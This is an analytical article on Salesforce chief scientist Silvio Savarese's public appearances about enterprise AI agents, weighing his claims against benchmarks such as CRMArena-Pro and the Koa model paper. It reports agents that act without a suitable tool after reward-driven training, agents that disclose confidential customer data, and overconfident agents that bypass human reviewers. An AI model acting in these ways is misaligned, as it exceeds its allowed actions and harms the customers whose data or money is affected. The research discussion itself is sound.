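# Silvio Savarese's interviews, podcasts and keynotes on enterprise AI agents

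## Silvio Savarese and the record of his public appearances

Silvio Savarese is a computer scientist who leads artificial intelligence research at Salesforce, a San Francisco company that makes customer relationship management (CRM) software, which businesses use to keep track of customers, sales and support requests. He began in computer vision and robotics and was a tenured professor at Stanford University before joining Salesforce in 2021. Since 2023 he has talked about AI agents in interviews, press briefings, podcasts and conference sessions. Agents are programs that carry out tasks for a business rather than only answering questions. He argues that businesses need agents that are not only capable but can also be trusted to do the same task correctly every time, a goal he calls Enterprise General Intelligence.

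### Career and appointments

Savarese started his doctorate in 2000, during one of the "AI winters" when the field had lost funding and interest, as he recalled in Asseo's *The State of AI*, the edited transcript of a conference conversation. He earned his PhD in electrical engineering from the California Institute of Technology in 2005, according to Salesforce's *Silvio Savarese*, an older company biography. Sea's *Dr. Silvio Savarese* lists his later positions: assistant professor at the University of Michigan from 2008 to 2013, assistant professor at Stanford from September 2013, associate professor with tenure from April 2017, and Salesforce from April 2021. Savarese has been on the board of Sea, a Singapore internet company, since August 2024.

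In *‘We’re Interested in Huge Leaps’*, an interview published by his employer, Salesforce, Savarese said his early research modelled how people identify what is in a photograph. He then worked on inferring what people in a scene are doing and what they intend, which led him towards language. At Stanford he also worked on robot perception, and his group taught robots with large arms to cook an omelette or make espresso. He said he left full-time academia because he wanted his research to reach people through products, and because major progress in AI had come to require computing resources and business data on a scale that Salesforce could offer.

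Short descriptions of Savarese's time at Stanford are sometimes inexact. Metacast's podcast listing, *Silvio Savarese, EVP Salesforce, From Ivory Tower to Corporate Labs* (2024), gives it as nearly 11 years, but it was about seven and a half according to Sea's dates. He has been an adjunct professor at the university since 2021.

Savarese is now executive vice president and chief scientist at Salesforce. The company describes his remit as research on enterprise intelligence, trust, developer productivity and operational efficiency. According to his biography on the Salesforce site, he focuses on technology that will affect businesses in the next 6 to 18 months. He still publishes with his researchers. *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an article he wrote with three co-authors on persuasion and negotiation between shopping agents, was published on 4 December 2026.

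Most introductions of Savarese mention two outside honours, which deserve different weight. One is his place on TIME magazine's 2024 list of the 100 most influential people in AI. The entry, *Silvio Savarese* (2024), is mostly about Salesforce products and ends with a disclosure that TIME's owner and co-chair, Marc Benioff, is the chief executive of Salesforce. The listing is therefore weak evidence of how people outside the company rate Savarese's work, although nothing suggests that Benioff chose him.

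The second honour came from the United Nations, which has no such tie. In 2026 the General Assembly appointed him to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and the United Nations' *Panel Members* lists him under Italy as one of 40 members. The United Nations created the panel by a resolution of 26 August 2025 to assess how AI is changing people's lives. The panel is to produce annual evidence-based reports on AI's opportunities and risks, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United Nations says that three UN-system bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates and that members serve in a personal capacity, so Savarese does not represent Salesforce. Other members from industry work at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. By April 2026 the panel had begun a study of AI's global impact and was preparing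 for its first in-person meeting, as Lennon and Mohamed (2026) reported in *Putting humans at the centre*.

### The vocabulary of the appearances

Large language models, or LLMs, "are trained to auto-complete text", Savarese said in Computer Weekly's *Salesforce shifts focus from AI models to agentic AI*, meaning that they learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In the conversation with Asseo, he explained how they grew so large. The statistical models of his student days worked only after people had preprocessed the data. The neural networks that replaced them from about 2010 could use raw data. Transformers, the network design behind today's LLMs, also needed no human labels, so developers could train them on billions of tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes.

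An AI agent is software built around an LLM that plans a task and carries it out with tools. It might look up an order, check the returns policy and issue a refund. Savarese divides an agent into four parts: a memory, a reasoning "brain" that breaks the task into steps, an interface for text or voice, and function calling, which lets the model send instructions to other software. His team builds what he calls large action models for function calling. He has also distinguished agents from assistants. An assistant works with one person, learns that person's preferences and takes guidance along the way, whereas an agent serves a group or a whole organisation in a set role. A moment later on the same stage, though, he called the two "both types of agents", so his general remarks about agents may refer to either.

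A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. It matters more in an agent than in a chatbot, because an agent can act on the false statement before anyone reads it.

The Trust Layer is Salesforce's set of safeguards between users and models. Computer Weekly lists data masking (hiding sensitive details from the model), zero data retention (the model's provider keeps no copy) and audit trails. These measures protect data and let a company reconstruct what happened, but they do not make answers correct. According to a sponsored article in VentureBeat, Salesforce relies for accuracy on "grounding", supplying the model with relevant company records at the time of the request.

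Agentforce, launched in 2024, is Salesforce's product for companies to design, build and run agents. SIForce is a different Salesforce platform, called AIForce until October 2026, when Benioff adopted President Trump's preferred label, "super intelligence", as Stan (2026) reported in *Salesforce renames AIForce to SIForce after Trump’s push*. Dreamforce is the company's annual customer conference in San Francisco. The 2026 conference ran for three days in September and offered more than 1,200 sessions, according to Salesforce's *Sessions at Dreamforce 2026*.

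Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, coined the phrase "jagged intelligence" in 2024 for models that do hard things well and fail at some easy ones. A model may pass the bar exam and then get a simple riddle wrong, as Goldman (2025) put it in *Wanted*. Salesforce uses the phrase a little differently, for the gap between an LLM's raw intelligence and its consistent performance when it powers an agent. A model can be jagged in one sense but not the other. It might fail the same easy riddle every time, which is predictable, or it might handle every kind of task but get each one wrong one time in ten. Savarese is mostly concerned with the second problem. He uses "consistency" to mean getting the same task right on every try, including when the wording or the details change slightly.

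### What each kind of appearance can show

Savarese speaks for Salesforce, a company that sells agents. His appearances record what he claimed, but confirming those claims takes later events or measurements, preferably by people outside the company. His commercial interest does not make him wrong, and he often says that agents fall short. Even those admissions should be read with some care, because Salesforce usually has a product or research project to offer as the remedy.

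Salesforce has the least control over interviews with reporters, who pick the questions and decide what to print. Goldman's piece for a Fortune newsletter and the Computer Weekly article both came from such interviews. The Australian business outlet Capital Brief covered OpenAI's GPT-5 model, rather than a Salesforce announcement, in *'We haven't seen a breakthrough'*. Readers of these interviews get selected quotations but seldom the questions that prompted them, and neither Goldman nor Computer Weekly included a second expert's view alongside Savarese's. A lukewarm verdict on a rival's new model also suits Salesforce, which tells customers that the value lies in the agent and not the underlying model.

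At a press briefing, the company chooses the date, subject and speakers, and several reporters hear the same prepared lines. In May 2025, VentureBeat and AIM Research's *Jagged Intelligence Is What’s Wrong With Enterprise AI According to Salesforce* both printed Savarese's remark that AI is not "a casual pastime" for businesses. Both report the same statement, so they don't count as two separate confirmations.

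Reporters sometimes add context that the company left out. In August 2025 Savarese presented simulated business environments for testing agents, and VentureBeat's report also mentioned a recent data theft that had affected more than 700 organisations among Salesforce's customers. Accounts of the March 2026 briefing on a research programme called AI Foundry differ widely. CIO.com's *Salesforce AI Research identifies trends shaping agentic AI* (2026) keeps largely to the speakers' own terms, and Semjonova covered the announcement for the trade site Salesforce Ben. Wall (2026), in *Two Axes, Three Big Bets*, liked the direction but pointed out that other firms had sold tools like the one demonstrated for years. She left open whether the programme would prove to be "a rebranding exercise".

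Podcasts allow more time and follow-up questions, but the hosts' relationships to Salesforce differ. Tech Disruptors' *Salesforce Chief Scientist on the Ingredients for Effective AI* (2024) is a conversation with Anurag Rana, a technology analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, whose job is to assess companies such as Salesforce. Forward Future, an AI newsletter and show, spoke to him at Dreamforce 2025, as did the media company Every for its podcast *AI & I*. Every labels its episode as containing sponsored content in partnership with Salesforce. The episode's description credits his team with AI that powers more than 13,000 businesses, a company figure that nobody in that setting had a reason to question.

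Salesforce has the most control over Savarese's appearances at its own events. Itai Asseo, who moderated the 2024 Dreamforce conversation, works in the research organisation that Savarese leads, and the other guest, Peter Schwartz, is the company's chief futurist. Asseo credited Salesforce's researchers with "some of the original papers about the transformer". Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, but neither guest qualifies the remark in the published transcript. In 2025 Savarese appeared with Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, and the only published account of the session that quotes anyone is Salesforce's *On-the-Ground Reporting from the World’s Biggest AI Conference* (2025). In 2026 he appeared with Uri Yerushalmi, chief AI officer of Fetcherr, and the recording, Salesforce's *The Agentic Edge*, is on a streaming service that Salesforce produces.

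The Q&A from Savarese's employer is good evidence for his reasons and biography but poor evidence for a product's merits. The same is true of articles under his name, at least one of which ran as a sponsor post on the technology site GeekWire.

### The main appearances by date

| Date | Outlet or event | Kind | Length | Written record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undated, after April 2021 | Salesforce website | Employer's own Q&A | Not applicable | Edited questions and answers |
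| 12 August 2024 | *AI and the Future of Work*, episode 297 (Metacast) | Podcast | 39 min | Transcript |
| September 2024 | Dreamforce, with Peter Schwartz (Asseo) | Stage conversation, Salesforce moderator | Not given | Edited transcript |
| 5 December 2024 | Tech Disruptors, Bloomberg Intelligence | Podcast | Not given | Summary |
| About 1 May 2025 | Benchmarks and models (VentureBeat) | Press briefing | Not given | Quotations |
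| 22 May 2025 | Fortune (Goldman) | Reporter's interview | Not applicable | Quotations |
| Late August 2025 | Simulation and testing (VentureBeat) | Press briefing | Not given | Quotations |
| 2025, after August | Capital Brief | Reporter's interview | Not applicable | Quotations |
| Undated, probably 2025 | Computer Weekly | Reporter's interview | Not applicable | Quotations |
| October 2025 | Forward Future Live at Dreamforce (Forward Future) | Live show | Not given | Host's summary |
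| October 2025 | *AI & I* at Dreamforce (Every) | Podcast, sponsored content | Over 12 min | Summary and timestamps |
| 16 October 2025 | Dreamforce, with Andrew Ng (Salesforce) | Stage conversation | Not given | One answer by Ng |
| 25 March 2026 | AI Foundry (CIO.com) | Press briefing | Not given | Quotations |
| 15 September 2026 | Dreamforce, with Uri Yerushalmi (Salesforce) | Stage conversation | 29 min | Video with transcript |

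A few of the dates are inferences. Asseo's transcript is undated, but the speakers treat the launch of Agentforce as news, and a photograph in Ma (2025) places Dreamforce 2024 in mid-September. VentureBeat's first report refers to technologies "announced Thursday", and a companion article, Salesforce's *From Hype to Trust* (2025), is dated 1 May 2025, which was a Thursday. The August briefing was for an announcement that Salesforce dates to 27 August.

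The type of record, listed in the last column, limits how closely anyone can hold Savarese to his words. Transcripts let a reader see each question and its answer. Forward Future's article likens workers who direct agents to orchestra conductors, but it is hard to tell from the summary alone whether Savarese or the writer made the comparison. The published account of the session with Ng includes nothing Savarese said.

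## Interviews: trust, confidence and consistency

Four published interviews, from August 2023 to late 2025, contain most of Savarese's argument that businesses need agents they can trust. He was mainly concerned in the first two with whether a model's answers are true, and in the later two he asked whether an agent does the same job properly every time.

### Grounding, and agents that act without prompts

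In *Chief Scientist for Salesforce AI Offers a Glimpse into the Future of Generative AI*, a Salesforce Q&A dated 16 August 2023, Savarese's remedy for hallucination was to ground the model in the customer's own records, so that it relies less on what it absorbed in training. This works only if the records contain the right answer and the model sticks to them. *How We Cut Inference Spend by Right-Sizing Our Models* (Salesforce, 2026), by the company's Jayesh Govindarajan, reports that Salesforce has since added a second model to check whether answers rest on the customer's data, which suggests that grounding alone was not enough.

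Savarese also predicted that generative AI, which had so far produced something only when a user asked, would move on to "proactive" large action models (LAMs) that find and solve problems without prompts. He expected LAMs to test and debug code and to collect data from the internet. Several could work as a team under a LAM "director", which would coordinate the others and answer to a person overseeing the project.

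Salesforce has moved some way towards the team, since its agents now pass each request through several models with separate jobs. Agents that start work unasked are less evident. In September 2026 the company launched Koa, a model for agents. Koa learns largely from simulated conversations that a customer opens, according to *Salesforce Koa* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper that Savarese co-authored. Koa's main benchmark also consists of conversations with a simulated user.

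Savarese's use of the term LAM has changed. In a post on the Salesforce site, he applied it to agents themselves, "software entities capable of performing tasks on their own". By the time he spoke to Computer Weekly, he was using it for one component of an agent, the model that sends instructions to other software. His 2023 forecasts about LAMs are therefore about whole agents, and a LAM that is good at calling software does not fulfil them.

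### A score for doubtful answers

In March 2024, at Salesforce's TrailblazerDX developer conference, Savarese said that failing to build consumer trust "could lead to the next AI winter". He had begun his doctorate during an earlier AI winter. His warning was conditional and had no date, so the growth of AI since then neither confirms nor refutes it.

Analytics India Magazine's *Salesforce Anchors Trust in the Generative AI Era* reported that Savarese's team was developing a part of the Trust Layer that would estimate the AI's confidence in each output. Doubtful outputs would go to a person, possibly for three or four rounds of checking. That person would need some way to see where an output came from, and a second planned component would explain the steps that led to it.

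A confidence score is useful only if wrong answers tend to get low scores. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 requests and gets 100 wrong, and the company can pay people to check the 200 with the lowest scores. If the score is good, those 200 might include 90 of the errors, leaving only 10 among the other 800. If the score is unrelated to accuracy, the 200 will include about 20 errors, and the other 800 will still be wrong about 10% of the time, even though the company paid for the checks. Savarese gave Analytics India Magazine no figures on how well his team's score predicted errors.

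### The riddle and the goal of EGI

In May 2025, Savarese described the four parts of an agent to Goldman and called reasoning the weak point. He said LLMs could handle more and more kinds of tasks but still lacked common sense, and gave a riddle from his team's research as an example.

In the riddle, a man wants to row a fox, a chicken and some corn across a river. He can't leave the fox alone with the chicken, or the chicken alone with the corn, because one would eat the other. In the traditional puzzle, his boat holds him and one item, so he needs seven crossings. In the version Savarese's team used, the boat holds him and all three items, so he needs only one. A ChatGPT model released in 2024 told him to take the chicken over, return alone, take the fox over, bring the chicken back, take the corn over, return alone, and take the chicken over again.

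Nothing gets eaten under this plan, but it is the answer to the traditional puzzle. The model most likely reproduced a familiar solution and missed the changed condition. A business agent could make the same mistake by applying the standard returns policy to a customer whose contract has different terms.

Goldman wrote that the riddle confounds "even the most advanced LLM", but the answer she printed came from one unnamed model from the previous year, which is too little to support that claim. The example also illustrates a lack of capability rather than of consistency, since a model might give the same seven crossings every time. Salesforce has released SIMPLE, a dataset of 225 questions of this kind that are easy for people and hard for AI.

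Savarese used the riddle to argue that companies should not judge AI by its progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches or surpasses people at virtually all cognitive tasks. He called AGI "a moving target", because people keep adding tasks. Enterprise General Intelligence (EGI) would be far easier to establish, he said, because it has two axes, an agent's capability to solve complex business problems and its consistency in doing so. An agent that assists a sales representative, for instance, has to remember its earlier steps and take past conversations into account, and do both accurately each time.

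He named the axes and their four quadrants in the Salesforce essay *How Enterprise General Intelligence (EGI) Will Form a New Business Imperative*. A "Prodigy" is capable but inconsistent, and a "Workhorse" does a narrow range of simple tasks reliably, as some traditional software does. A "Generalist" is weak on both axes, and EGI is the "Champion", which is strong on both.

However, Savarese set no score on either axis at which a system would count as EGI, and a company would still have to choose the tasks, the pass mark and the number of repeats. His essay also widens consistency to include integration with existing systems and compliance with governance rules, which repeated trials of a task would not measure. He is also unclear about how close the goal is. He writes that Champions are "already beginning to emerge", but his example of true EGI is a research report on a company going public,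 of a standard that only human analysts can currently reach. Savarese may be right that EGI is easier to define than AGI, but he has not yet defined it precisely enough for anyone to tell whether a given agent has achieved it.

### Why an average score hides consistency

His case for measuring consistency separately is stronger. Two hypothetical agents could each average 80% on the same 100 tasks. The first always passes the same 80 and fails the other 20. The second has an 80% chance of passing any task on each try, independent of earlier results. A test that runs each task once would give both agents about the same score.

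If each agent tries every task five times and gets credit only for tasks it gets right every time, the first agent still scores 80. The second has a 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, chance of getting credit for each task, so it scores about 33. To score 80 this way, it would have to pass each task about 96% of the time on a single try.

After a trial, a company can give the first agent the 80 tasks it does well and leave the other 20 to people. It can't divide the work this way with the second agent, which may fail any task on any day. But the second agent has an advantage that Savarese's argument leaves out. If a wrong answer is easy to recognise and does no harm, the company can ask again, and five tries will almost always include a correct one. Retrying doesn't help with an agent that issues refunds, because a second attempt doesn't reverse the first payment.

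### Agents over models, and small models over large ones

The Computer Weekly interview is undated, but it links to a forecast of Australian IT spending for 2026 and describes EGI as a current Salesforce goal, so it probably comes from the second half of 2025. In it, Savarese repeated that businesses do not need AI that can "solve math problems or pass college examinations". He went further than he had with Goldman, arguing that the value for a company lies in the agent, not the underlying model, and saying that "the whole company is moving away from being obsessed with models".

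Savarese still recommended different models for different jobs. Small, specialised models can run agents with narrow jobs, such as processing a product return or managing a password. They match big models "as long as the use case is well specified", he said, and use less computing power and energy. Larger models remain useful for coordinating several agents in a complex workflow.

In Salesforce's *From Copilot to CoOrchestration* (2023), Savarese had already proposed using teams of small models instead of one giant model. One would take notes in a customer meeting, another would draw conclusions from them, and others would update the records and send follow-up messages. Engineers could then trace a fault to a single component. His researchers acted on the idea. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported the release of xLAM, a family of smaller models for using tools, and *xGen-small Technical Report* (Nijkamp,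 Pang and colleagues, 2025), which Savarese co-wrote, presented general models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training.

Govindarajan's article gives some evidence that small models work for narrow jobs. At the start of 2025, Agentforce ran entirely on one rented model. Salesforce then tuned open-source models to handle certain steps. Its model for sorting incoming requests, tuned from one with 20 billion parameters, responds in about 26 milliseconds, compared with 1,446 for a general frontier model. Salesforce also says accuracy on safety topics rose from 95% to 99%. These are company figures, and a table in the same article gives different response times, about 50 milliseconds and one second. A frontier model still does the core multi-step reasoning, which fits Savarese's exception for complex work.

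### Koa and the claim about moving away from models

Salesforce launched Koa at Dreamforce in September 2026 as its first reasoning model built specifically for CRM. *Salesforce packs 27 years of CRM know-how into Koa* (Goldstuck, 2026) reports that Marc Benioff said the company's most valuable creation was its knowledge of how business works, and that with Koa "the knowledge is put inside the model itself". Benioff's claim is hard to reconcile with Savarese's statement that the value is not in the model. Savarese's author page on the Salesforce site also lists an article called *Why We Post-Trained Our Own Reasoning Model*.

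"Post-trained" is an important qualification. Salesforce did not build Koa from nothing but gave further training to an open model from the chip maker Nvidia. The method follows what Savarese had told Computer Weekly about LAMs, that their training includes feedback on how the environment reacts to an action. Developers at Salesforce write a specification of an agent's tools and rules. A program turns it into simulated conversations, in which another model plays the customer and Koa tries to help by calling tools. A judge model then checks a numbered list of things the customer needed. If Koa repeated the same tool call twice in a row, its reward is zero. Otherwise:

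reward = number of needs resolved ÷ total number of needs

Koa makes several attempts at each task, and the training strengthens the behaviour in attempts that earned more than the others.

The results partly support his view of specialised models. On a Salesforce benchmark of 97 business tasks, Chen and colleagues found that Koa completed 87%, up from 79% before the extra training. It matched an Nvidia model with 550 billion parameters and beat OpenAI's older GPT-4.1, which completed 82%. GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash both reached 91%, or four more tasks than Koa. In customer service, the field of his product-return example, Koa stayed at 77% after the extra training, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini both scored 92%. Judging by the percentages, there were only 13 customer service tasks, so the gap is two tasks.

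Salesforce was less careful in its publicity. At the launch, the company said Koa matched or exceeded leading models with three times fewer errors (Wheatley, 2026, *Salesforce debuts Koa, a specialized model built to reason about CRM data*). None of the paper's main results shows an advantage that large over GPT-5.5, which failed 9% of the 97 tasks, while Koa failed 13%.

Koa is also not small by the standard of Savarese's earlier examples. It has 120 billion parameters, although the model it builds on uses only 12 billion at a time, according to Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). Generating each word therefore takes an amount of computation closer to that of a small model, but the company still has to keep all 120 billion parameters in memory.

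The paper's main results also lack the measurement that Savarese has argued for most. On one public test of customer service conversations, the researchers ran every task four times but reported the average rather than the share of tasks that Koa got right on all four tries. The average would not distinguish between the two imaginary agents above.

Koa conflicts mostly with the slogan. It is compatible with his advice to match the model to the job, and he told Computer Weekly in the same interview that his team was making its own LAMs. He was exaggerating even then when he said the whole company was moving away from models, because Salesforce was already replacing parts of one rented model with several of its own. By late 2026, Salesforce was presenting a model as the place where its knowledge is kept.

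In 2024, Savarese told Analytics India Magazine that Salesforce strictly excludes customer data from training. This is consistent with the Koa paper, which says the model was trained only on public and synthetic data. It is less clear whether the smaller models in Govindarajan's article were also trained without customer data. He writes that Salesforce tuned them "on the patterns of millions of jobs" that its agents had processed, but he doesn't say whether those patterns included anything from customers' records.

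### Agents that know their limits

Savarese told Computer Weekly that an agent which is "super confident" may hallucinate and bypass the people who should check it. He said agents should assess their own confidence and hand off the decisions they are less sure of. In his EGI essay, he also advises companies to set the level of confidence an agent must reach before it acts alone, and to supervise it more closely where mistakes would be more serious.

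Savarese spoke of getting an agent to judge its own confidence as an unsolved problem. In March 2024 his team had been developing a confidence score, and well over a year later he was saying that it was important "to find some way" for an agent to do this. Salesforce's practice since then suggests that self-assessment is unreliable. Govindarajan writes that general models tend to rate their own work too highly, so the company uses a separate model to grade it. He says this judges more accurately whether an agent followed its instructions and finished the task, but he publishes no numbers. If he is right, a company should not let an agent alone decide when to call a person.

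Koa's results are a more exact warning, although they measure its choice of actions and not any confidence it states. Part of a public test, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, gives a model requests that none of its tools can meet, so it should call none of them. The base model did this correctly 71.67% of the time, and a first stage of training left the score unchanged. After a second stage, on tasks modelled on Salesforce's own agents, the score fell to 62.70%. The version Salesforce deployed scores 63.79%, compared with 85.41% for GPT-5.5. Over the same training, Koa improved from 68.75% to 81.25% at calling a tool when one did fit.

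The reward probably explains part of this. When a customer's need depends on company data, Koa earns credit only for an answer based on a successful tool call, so the training favours acting. But both stages used the same reward and the drop came only with the second, so the Salesforce tasks must also have contributed. Specialised training made Koa better at its intended work but also more likely to act when it had no suitable tool. The lack of a suitable tool is one of the limits that Savarese wants agents to recognise.

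## Press briefings on testing and simulation, and the results behind them

A company that can't rely on an agent to recognise its own limits has to find those limits by testing. At two press briefings in 2025, Savarese proposed testing agents in artificial businesses, where their mistakes harm nobody. His team had built three such businesses, and he co-authored the papers that describe them.

### SIMPLE and CRMArena, May 2025

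At the May briefing, Shelby Heinecke, a research manager at Salesforce, presented SIMPLE, the set of 225 easy questions in the style of the river riddle. She said that AI is "jagged" and that fixing this starts with measuring it. VentureBeat described SIMPLE as a way to quantify inconsistency, but it tests capability, as the riddle does. Neither VentureBeat nor Salesforce's announcement gave any model's score.

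Savarese presented CRMArena, which is closer to real work, as a tool for finding where agents fail and then improving them. Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2024) had published *CRMArena* the previous November. They invented a shoe company, used GPT-4o to generate four years of its orders and support cases, and loaded the data into a real Salesforce system. Agents then answered 1,170 questions, 130 for each of nine customer service tasks. The tasks included routing a new case to the right employee and finding the region that closed cases fastest. Nine of the ten daily Salesforce users who tried the system rated it realistic or very realistic.

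VentureBeat reported that leading agents succeeded less than 65% of the time "at function-calling". That figure is the average score across the nine tasks, not the share of individual tool calls that worked. The best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 57.7% when it wrote its own database queries and 64.3% when it could use 27 functions that the researchers had written for these tasks. The functions also raised GPT-4o's score from 38.2% to 54.4%, but the score of the smaller GPT-4o mini fell from 28.3% to 19.5%.

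The average combines very uneven results. With the functions, o1 scored 99.2% at finding a product's most common complaint and 24.6% at finding breaches of company policy. The right answer was "None" for 30% of the policy questions, so a program that always answered "None" would have scored higher on them than o1.

Huang and colleagues also measured consistency in Savarese's sense. They ran GPT-4o ten times on eight of the tasks and found that its chance of being right on every try dropped as the number of tries grew. The drop was about equally steep for all three agent designs. VentureBeat's report of the briefing omits this, although the result supports Savarese's argument better than the 65% figure does.

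### Flight simulators and CRMArena-Pro, August 2025

"Pilots don't learn to fly in a storm; they train in flight simulators," Savarese said at the August briefing, arguing that agents should train the same way. The comparison is weak because engineers can check a flight simulator against the physics of a real aircraft, whereas the customers in Salesforce's simulations are themselves simulated by language models. Jason Wu, who led the work, said at the same briefing that carelessly generated data can give "over optimistic results", VentureBeat reported.

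*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) describes the new simulation, which expanded the test to 19 tasks in service, sales and price quotation, with 4,280 questions. It uses two invented companies, one selling to businesses and one to consumers, with about 84,000 records between them. Experts were less impressed than they had been with the shoe company. Of those asked, 66.7% rated the data for the company selling to businesses realistic or highly realistic, and 62.3% said the same of the other company's. Salesforce's *Introducing eVerse* later gave a figure of 90% right after describing CRMArena-Pro, but that figure matches the earlier study of ten people.

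In half of the experiments, the agent received the whole request at once. In the other half, a simulated customer revealed the details gradually, and the agent had to ask for what was missing. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of nine models overall. Its scores at the company that sells to businesses were:

| Skill | Whole request at once | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Following a set workflow | 83.0% | 54.5% |
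| Querying a database and calculating | 57.6% | 38.3% |
| Checking compliance with policy | 41.0% | 27.0% |
| Finding answers in documents and transcripts | 34.7% | 20.7% |
| Average | 54.1% | 35.1% |

The researchers read 20 of Gemini's failed attempts. In nine of them, it had not obtained all the information it needed.

VentureBeat said that LLMs alone succeed only 35% of the time in complex scenarios. That figure is from the conversation column, where it is the best result of any model at either company. The worst was 14.9%. Savarese said the briefing was mainly about "the consistency aspect", which an average doesn't measure. Salesforce also announced a second test, the Agentic Benchmark for CRM, which scores accuracy, cost, speed, safety and environmental impact, but not consistency.

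Salesforce concluded from CRMArena-Pro that generic agents without a robust platform "are simply not enterprise-ready". Huang and colleagues gave each model a basic agent design and two search tools, and did not run Agentforce on the same tasks. Their results show that generic agents fell short in 2025, but not that Salesforce's platform closes the gap.

The VentureBeat reporter also writes that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots fail to reach production, paraphrasing a recent MIT report without naming or quoting it. The reporter does not attribute this claim to Savarese. The figure is weak support for simulation, because companies abandon pilots for many reasons, including cost and poor data.

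### Confidential data

CRMArena-Pro also tested whether agents would withhold confidential information. The researchers asked them for other customers' phone numbers and orders, internal sales analyses, and unpublished pricing rules, all of which the agents should have refused to provide. With their ordinary instructions, each of the nine models refused less than 3% of the time.

The researchers then told the agents to decline requests for private data. When the request came in a single message, Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusals rose from 0.4% to 24.2%, but its score on ordinary customer questions fell from 38.8% to 33.1%. GPT-4o mini improved most, refusing 62.9% of the time with no loss on ordinary questions, although it answered few of those correctly to begin with. Even that rate would be far too low for a company handling private data. Ordinary access controls would be safer, because they stop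 the agent from opening records that the customer has no right to see.

### Results from newer models

These scores are all for models from 2024 and early 2025. Salesforce's *CRMArena Leaderboard* still lists o1 first, so it doesn't show what current agents can do.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, October 2026) is a new Salesforce test of 555 tasks in which agents converse with a simulated customer and change records. An agent passes a task only if it meets every listed requirement, such as taking the right actions, leaving the right final records and doing nothing forbidden. The sixteen systems tested passed between 64.3% and 83.6% of the tasks. The tasks differ from those in CRMArena-Pro, so the results don't show how much any one skill has improved. But the 35% figure is clearly out of date as a description of what language models can do in a CRM system.

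Strict grading catches mistakes that looser checks miss. In one conversation, an agent charged a customer $15.50 twice. It had taken the required actions in the right order and its reply was fine, so only a check of the customer's loyalty points revealed the mistake. For four systems that the researchers examined closely, grading only the replies would have overstated success by about 11 percentage points.

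Customer support was the hardest area, where the sixteen systems averaged 56%. Progress since the 2025 briefings has been large but uneven, and newer models also do badly on some office work outside CRM. In *EmailBench* (2026), a test of email and scheduling tasks, the best of eight configurations passed 33.5% of 206 scenarios, and GPT-5.5 passed 27.7%.

### Does consistency lag behind capability?

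Savarese's larger claim is that a model can be very capable and still unreliable. In November 2026, Google researchers published a direct test of this, though on short questions rather than business tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and variants.

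The gap was much wider for some other models. Each of the 12 models compared could solve at least 98.5% of the groups if one success in several attempts was enough, but the share they solved consistently ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. A company that looked only at the first measure would think the models were almost equally good.

The exam probably exaggerates how often models fail at easy things, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong. Errors in visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and they matter little to an agent that reads database records.

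Consistency and capability are different measurements, but they tend to rise together. The most consistent model in the exam was also one of the five most accurate. *BC-Bench* (2026), a test on business-management software, compared how well two versions of Claude fixed bugs. The newer version's average success rate was 5.3 points higher, and the share of bugs it fixed on all five runs was 11.9 points higher. A higher success rate can produce a larger gain in consistency by itself. If each try is independent, raising an agent's success rate from 80% to 85.3% raises its chance of five successes in a row from 33% to 45%. Better models will therefore provide some of the consistency Savarese wants, without separate work on consistency.

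For CRM tasks, the most useful evidence comes from Banerjee and colleagues running their whole test three times. The top system, Gemini 3.8 Flash, averaged 85.5% per run and passed 78.2% of the tasks all three times. If it had been equally likely to fail any task on any run, it would have passed only about 63% all three times. Its failures are therefore concentrated in certain tasks, which a company could identify and give to people. Its inconsistency is still a problem, because about one in twelve of its successes was on a task it failed in another run.

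### How eVerse works

In autumn 2025, Salesforce announced eVerse, a system that uses simulations to train agents as well as test them. Savarese explained it in Stack Overflow's *Simulating lousy conversations*, a Q&A from December 2025. The process has five steps:

1. Software turns a small sample of data into many artificial cases, such as an angry customer calling about a bill on a windy street.
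2. The agent handles each case.
3. Salesforce scores the result. Some checks are factual, such as whether the agent took the correct action, and others estimate whether the simulated customer was satisfied. People review certain critical cases.
4. Reinforcement learning, guided by feedback from human experts, makes the behaviour that scored well more likely.
5. The cycle repeats, concentrating on whatever the agent still gets wrong.

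Salesforce used eVerse to run thousands of simulated calls before it launched Agentforce Voice, its product for telephone agents. Its announcements do not give error rates from before and after this testing, so they do not show how much the simulations helped.

Savarese's explanation leaves two points unclear. He told Stack Overflow that the artificial cases start from "small amounts of real enterprise data", while *Introducing eVerse* describes completely synthetic training grounds in which customers' data stays "completely untouched". Both statements could be true if the real data isn't customers' data, but he didn't say where it comes from. He also said the simulations will stop being useful once they have covered every unusual case, but later in the same Q&A he said unusual cases never run out. The second answer is more plausible, because products and regulations keep changing.

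Training in simulations has better published evidence behind it than Salesforce has given for eVerse. The company's Koa model learned in a similar cycle. In a test using hand-labelled tool calls, Chen and colleagues found that Koa made the right call with the right details 84.8% of the time, a modest gain over the 81.9% scored by the model it was built from.

Their simulation could also mislead, because a single smaller model wrote the customer's messages and the tools' responses and also judged Koa's work. If that model misunderstood how refunds work, it could invent a wrong response and then reward Koa for accepting it. Chen and colleagues also tested on cases from outside the simulation, which is the way to catch such errors.

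### The UCSF Health figures

Salesforce is trying out eVerse with UCSF Health, a San Francisco hospital system, on patients' billing questions. Savarese said that much of the knowledge needed to answer them is "trapped in people's heads". When the agent can't answer a question, it refers it to a human expert, and the system saves the answer for similar cases.

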